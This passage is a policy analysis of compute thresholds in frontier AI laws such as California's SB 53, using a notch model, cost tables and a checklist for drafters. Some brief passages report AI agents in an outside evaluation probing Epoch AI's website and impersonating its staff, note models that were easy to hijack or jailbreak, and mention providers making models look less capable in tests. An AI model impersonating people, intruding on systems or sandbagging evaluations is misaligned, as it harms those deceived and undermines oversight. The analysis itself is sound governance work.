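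It is harder to say whether the compute threshold covered these models, because there are no reliable public figures for their training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers, including these four, use for research, training and serving customers. A company's total capacity doesn't reveal the size of a single training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could therefore afford a run above 10^26, but its spending doesn't show which of its models passed the threshold.

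If a model in one of these incidents was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, SB 53's duties for frontier models would not have applied to it, even though its developer was large. That would be a gap in the compute threshold. If the model was trained with more, the incident happened even though the duties applied. Changing the threshold would not help then, and legislators would need to look at what the law requires of companies already above it.

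California's reporting rule may miss such incidents however much compute the developer used. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that developers must report only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or in which a model deceives people in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another organisation's website without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to report it.

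Responsibility can also be divided between the company that trained a model and the one running it. In October 2026, agents in an outside evaluation involving Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they accessed no private data. A company that only runs evaluations on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the state laws, because it uses no training compute and would fall below any compute threshold.

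Models below the threshold can also pose risks when their developers aren't trying to avoid it. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models were below 10^26 in October 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, they were far easier to hijack or to prompt into breaking their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no evidence that DeepSeek chose their size because of an American law, and removing the cliff would not bring them under SB 53.

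## Choosing a threshold design that weakens the incentive

A developer stays below a threshold when complying would cost more than it would lose by training a smaller model. A drafter can weaken that incentive by reducing the jump in duties at the threshold, by making it less certain that a smaller training run will avoid them, or by tying them to something more expensive to change than the size of the run. Each approach makes the law harder to apply or gives companies a different way around it.

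The simplest change is to reduce the duties that apply above the threshold. Tam's *United States*, a November 2026 summary of frontier AI rules, describes Connecticut's law as narrower than California's, focusing on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. But lighter duties also protect the public less, and halving the compliance cost narrows the affected range by only about 30%. Most other designs keep the duties but change how they take effect.

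### Splitting the duties into steps

Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million and a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. With a single threshold at 10^26, developers planning up to 1.48 × 10^26 operations stop at the threshold. A graduated law could instead add duties costing $2.5 million at each of four thresholds. The table compares the two designs using the notch model. It assumes developers plan 100 runs in each doubling of training compute, which is far too many but makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

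| Design | Threshold | Compliance cost added | Runs that stop there | Their combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10^26 | $10 million | 57 | $176 million |
| Four steps | 10^26 | $2.5 million | 30 | $24 million |
| | 2 × 10^26 | $2.5 million | 22 | $18 million |
| | 4 × 10^26 | $2.5 million | 16 | $13 million |
| | 8 × 10^26 | $2.5 million | 11 | $9 million |
| Four steps, total | | $10 million | 79 | $64 million |

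The four steps reduce the combined loss by almost two-thirds. When the compliance cost is small compared with the cost of the run, the width of the affected range grows with the square root of the compliance cost, and the average loss within that range grows in proportion to the compliance cost. The combined loss is therefore roughly proportional to the compliance cost to the power of 1.5. A step with a quarter of the compliance cost causes about an eighth of the loss, so four steps cause about half. The loss falls further here because the later steps are at higher thresholds, where runs cost more and fewer developers would stay below the threshold to save $2.5 million.

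Under the graduated law, 79 developers stop short of a threshold, compared with 57 under the single-threshold law, but each avoids only a quarter of the duties. Together they avoid about $200 million of compliance work, compared with $570 million under the single threshold.

The drawback is that a graduated law exempts many developers from some duties even if none of them changes its plans in response. The developer of a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations would have a quarter of the duties, whereas a single threshold would impose all of them. For the 300 runs planned between 10^26 and 8 × 10^26, total compliance spending falls from about $2.4 billion to $1.3 billion.

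Starting the steps lower to avoid this, at 1.25 × 10^25, and reaching the full duties at 10^26 would make the combined loss only about a tenth smaller than with a single threshold. Runs at the lower thresholds are cheap, so avoiding a $2.5 million cost is a strong reason to stop there. The lowest step should therefore carry duties that cost very little.

More steps also mean more thresholds to dispute. If a law used the European Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates and each threshold were twice the previous one, an honest estimate could fall on the wrong side of a threshold for almost nine-tenths of all possible run sizes. If each threshold were ten times the previous one, the share would be about a quarter. Two steps of $5 million, at 10^26 and 10^27, would still halve the combined loss, so they are a better choice than four steps unless the regulator can check compute figures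 precisely.

Legislators have so far scaled duties mainly by financial measures, as in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. This helps small companies, but large ones still face the compute cliff, which only a second compute threshold would soften. Banking law gives some reason to think smaller steps would help, since bunching below $50 billion in assets fell after regulators replaced one large step with four smaller ones.

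Audit requirements would be fairly easy to tighten in steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for independent auditors who examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. A law could require AAL-1 at 10^26 operations and a stricter level at 10^27.

A regulatory fee could rise gradually with compute. If a law collected $10 million through a fee that rose evenly between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations, each operation in that range would cost 10% more. Only developers planning runs between 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^26 operations would cut them to the threshold, though those planning somewhat larger runs would trim them by about 9%. This replaces the notch with a kink, but it works only for duties that a law can divide, unlike a safety framework, half of which would be of little use.

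### Giving developers time to comply

Illinois gives a newly covered developer 90 days for its audit, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar allowance. The delay barely reduces the cost of compliance itself. At 10% interest, paying $10 million 90 days later saves about $250,000.

A 90-day allowance helps much more if preparing to comply would otherwise delay a release. In the earlier example of a $500-million-a-year model, five months of extra evaluation cost far more in lost sales than in salaries, and the allowance would remove more than half of that loss. But the developer could then sell the model before adopting a safety framework, which matters because new generations of models can arrive five months apart. A drafter can limit this risk by delaying only the framework and the audit, and requiring incident reports from the first day.

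France gives firms much longer. Under its 2019 PACTE law, many duties that begin at 50 employees, including profit-sharing, apply only after a firm has been at or above the threshold for five calendar years in a row. If it drops below for a year, the count starts again. An $8 million set-up cost due in five years is worth about $5 million today, so the delay makes growing past the threshold less expensive. But it also creates a strong new incentive to shrink just before the duties begin, because a firm in its fifth year can gain another five years by briefly dropping below the threshold.

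Five years would be far too long for AI. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^23 by the time the duties applied. A shorter version could suit a revenue threshold, because a company's sales may move above and below $500 million from year to year. The duties could apply after two consecutive years above $500 million, but at once above $1 billion, so that a fast-growing developer would not be exempt for longer than it is now.

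### Making a smaller run less certain to work

The EU's rebuttable presumption and the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP reduce what a provider gains by stopping short of the threshold. If a provider thought the Commission had a 50% chance of designating its smaller model anyway, stopping would avoid only half the compliance cost on average. With a compliance cost of $1 million and a run that costs $9.8 million, the top of the affected range would fall from 1.48 × 10^25 to 1.34 × 10^25 FLOP.

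An ordinary model's chance of designation is probably well below 50%, because the Commission has to learn about the model and justify designating it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and reach in the European market.

These rules give companies a reason to make their models look less capable. A provider contesting the presumption benefits if its model performs poorly in tests, and a provider below the threshold may prefer not to publish impressive results. One of the Annex XIII criteria also contains a threshold, under which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This should cause fewer problems than the compute threshold because it is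 one of several criteria and a provider that turns away business customers loses revenue.

Letting a regulator designate models below the threshold creates uncertainty for developers who have no intention of avoiding the law. A drafter can limit this uncertainty by listing the evidence that justifies designation, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, and allowing developers time to comply. Developers in California and New York don't face this uncertainty, because neither state can designate a model below its threshold.

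### Deciding who can change the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. In California, the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature once a year. If it recommended a change in early 2027 and the legislature passed one that September, the new threshold would normally apply from January 2028. If compute needs fall threefold each year, the advice would by then be out of date by a factor of about three. Reason Foundation, which broadly favours the California law's narrow scope, thinks the law's value will depend on such updates.

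The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a developer just below 10^26 operations would not have to worry about the department extending the duties to it. A developer planning a run just above the threshold might postpone it if it expected an increase. If a regulator can also lower the threshold, stopping just below it is less attractive, because the developer might have to comply a year later anyway.

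Lowering a threshold also strengthens the incentive to stay just below it, unless the duties become cheaper too. If a regulator cut the 10^26 threshold threefold each year to keep pace with better methods, the affected range at The Future Society's cost estimate would grow from 1.17 times the threshold to 1.31 times after one year and 1.55 times after two, even if chip prices stayed the same.

Changing the number may not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute will become a worse guide to capability as developers rely more on inference and reinforcement learning, however often a regulator adjusts the threshold. They also list counting questions that are likely to become harder:

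- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training?
- If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, does a smaller model built with that design fall under the law too?

States could answer these questions differently, so a model might count as a frontier model in one state but not in another with the same numerical threshold. A regulator with power over the counting rules could settle these questions faster than a legislature. But it would need enough technical staff to understand the answers, and developers would have good reason to lobby it about each one.

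### Requiring more than one test

Adding a revenue or research-spending threshold to a compute threshold can protect small companies, but how the two combine affects the incentive to stay below them. If the duties apply only to developers above both thresholds, a developer can avoid the duties by staying below whichever threshold is easier to stay below. If exceeding either threshold is enough, the developer has to stay below both.

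The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed the first arrangement in August 2026. Its blueprint for federal legislation would cover a developer that passes 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Covered developers would have heavy duties, including telling the government confidentially how far they had automated their own research. The government could also ask a court to halt a model's development or use if other measures failed.

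Like the cost test in SB 1047, the spending test would exempt larger models as chips got cheaper. If each operation cost half of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a developer that trained only one model could use 2 × 10^26 operations and still spend less than $100 million.

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the test "self-executing" because a company's own engineers and lawyers can tell when it applies. In its example, a fictional company called Unicorn AI plans a run four times the threshold after spending well over $100 million on training the year before. In the notch model, too, this company has no reason to stop at the threshold, since cutting the run to 10^26 would cost it about $250 million. The blueprint's test would be harder to apply to a developer planning 1.05 × 10^26, because a disputed invoice or a failed run could determine whether that developer is covered.

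### Using dangerous capabilities as the trigger

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* argues that policy should focus on capturing the most concerning capabilities without hampering frontier development, more than on finding the technically correct definition. A law could target those capabilities directly by imposing duties on the developer of any model that can, for example, give an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. One clear advantage over counting compute is that a developer who avoids the duties by removing the dangerous ability has still served the law's purpose.

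A developer could also avoid duties triggered by a model's ability by not testing for that ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a perverse incentive, and they consider it especially harmful because the public currently relies on large developers to find out what their models can do. If compliance cost $10 million, a company that skipped a $400,000 outside evaluation would save the $400,000 and might also save the $10 million.

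Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a law could define the dangerous properties clearly enough. Researchers disagree, for instance, about how to measure a tendency to deceive and whether laboratory examples predict how models will behave in use. Some properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out a trigger based on a clearly demonstrated and highly dangerous capability, provided legislators draft it cautiously.

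A capability threshold works better as a second stage, applied to models that exceed a compute threshold, as Heim and Koessler recommend. A developer could not avoid coverage by refusing to test, but it would still benefit if a test missed a capability, so a government body or an independent evaluator should choose the tests. The classified benchmarking process in the 2026 federal executive order would make it harder to train a model to pass the tests, but a developer could not know in advance whether the law would cover its model.

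### Regulating the company

In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they suggest that a law might count only spending on compute.

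Under this test, a developer gains nothing by trimming one training run unless its whole budget is near $1 billion. The notch model gives a rough estimate of the effect if each doubling of research spending is worth the same amount to the developer. A compliance cost of $10 million would then lead developers planning to spend up to about $1.15 billion to stop at $1 billion. That range extends 15% above the threshold, compared with 48% for a compute threshold of 10^26, because the compliance cost is much smaller than the research spending the law measures.

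The proposal also covers risks that no single model creates. A company might fail to protect a powerful algorithmic secret from a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models that together could do more than one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's processes fail, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products stay the same after they leave the factory.

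Company-wide duties also avoid some drafting problems. Under a model-based law, someone has to decide when a fine-tuned or updated model counts as a new one that needs a new report. A company-based law could require regular reports on significant new capabilities in any of the company's systems, with extra reports before major decisions. The company's duties would then be the same however it divided its products into models.

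Companies might respond by spreading research spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, because corporate, labour and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one. An artificial split would also be obvious because so few companies are near the frontier. This reasoning is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent laboratories that sell research to a developer.

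The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. A developer with a budget of $400 million could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for roughly half that budget and have no duties under the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the frontier can help many people build weapons, and say they don't have a very good answer. They think the largest developers would still need special rules then, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their test is therefore reasonable for studying the newest risks, but it is poorly suited to controlling a known danger once others can reproduce it cheaply.

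The sample clause would also need work, because it covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing models that can match or surpass typical human reasoning, and companies could argue about which projects qualify. Including planned spending closes the gap that a calendar-year test leaves for fast-growing companies, but it gives a company's internal budget legal consequences.

The proposed California ballot measure also defines its targets as companies. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), its commission would regulate businesses that conduct substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain thresholds of scale. Because the measure applies to businesses that do this research in California, it gives them a reason to move the research to another state. New York's law avoids this incentive by also covering models deployed or operating in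 the state.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a compromise in which a model triggers the law but the duties apply to the whole company. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations or with training compute that cost at least $100 million. SB 53 is already close to this, because it requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that covers its governance and internal use of models. The compromise keeps the broad duties but also the compute cliff, which may be steeper because one training run brings the whole company under the law.

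### What California's advisers recommend

California's expert groups have supported wider or more flexible coverage without settling on one threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written for the working group that Governor Newsom set up in 2024, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends choosing them to fit a clearly stated goal. It also recommends having a way to change both the metric and the number as technology develops. SB 53 follows this advice only in part, because changing either one requires new legislation.

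The report mentions two measures, compute and the number of users. The choice between them depends on the duty being imposed. A rule meant to warn the state before a dangerous model exists has to use a measure known before training, such as compute. A rule for reporting harm after release could reasonably use the number of people affected.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's November report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own practices and the government verifying their claims. That purpose favours covering more developers with light reporting duties, since a regulator learns nothing from exempt companies. Two contributors to the report have since joined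 Anthropic and OpenAI.

A week later, Newsom released recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted a panel of four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

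CalMatters reports that the recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut those systems down. A surcharge on auditors' fees would help pay for a public computing service.

Baseline standards for every developer would make the existing cliff smaller, because the cliff in the notch model is only the extra cost of passing the threshold. If full compliance costs $10 million and every developer must already spend $4 million on baseline standards, the jump at 10^26 is $6 million, and the top of the affected range falls from 1.48 × 10^26 to about 1.37 × 10^26. However, spending $4 million would ruin a small startup. If the legislature instead imposed all the new duties at 10^26, the cliff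 would be steeper than under SB 53.

California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but they would have to decide what "all AI companies" means before writing one. Read literally, the phrase includes a two-person business that fine-tunes an open model to answer customers' emails. CalMatters notes that the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, which would be a good reason to limit the baseline to general-purpose models above some modest size. That limit would be another threshold, but a harmless one if complying with the baseline duties cost little.

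### A checklist for drafters

1. Decide whether the law is meant to control a known dangerous ability or to watch for new ones. The compute threshold should fall over time in the first case and rise in the second.
2. Estimate the extra compliance cost at each threshold, including delays, fees and expected fines. If it is about 0.5% of the cost of a run at that threshold, the affected range ends about 10% above it. At 2%, it ends about 20% above.
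3. Put the cheapest duties at the lowest threshold, and leave enough space between thresholds for the expected error in compute estimates. With an error of 30%, a factor of ten is much safer than a factor of two.
4. State whether the count includes synthetic data, failed runs, merged models, distillation and training after release. Copy another jurisdiction's counting rules if they are good enough.
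5. If the law uses several financial tests, decide whether a company must pass all of them or only one, and test the wording on a laboratory with investors but no sales.
6. Start incident reporting as soon as a developer crosses the threshold, and allow extra time only for documents and audits.
7. Let a regulator move the threshold in both directions and change the measure, with reasons and enough notice for developers to finish runs they have already started.
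8. Give the regulator a limited power to designate dangerous models below the threshold, and list the evidence it needs.
9. Require developers to report their compute figures confidentially from half the main threshold upwards. If the report costs $10,000 to prepare, it would tempt only developers planning runs within about 2% of the reporting threshold.

A regulator could use the confidential figures to look for bunching just below the threshold, and could check planning documents to see whether those developers had intended larger runs. A rise in disputes over what counts as training would suggest that companies are trying to stay below the threshold by changing what gets counted.

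A threshold can fail even if nobody avoids it. If models below it match covered models in tests for dangerous abilities, or exempt developers have serious incidents, the law is missing models it should cover. If most of the reports come from companies whose models are years behind the frontier, and the regulator has no time to read them, the threshold is too low or the duties above it are too broad. A regulator should also check how many covered companies had to change anything to comply. If none did, there is probably little harm from the cliff or benefit from the duties.
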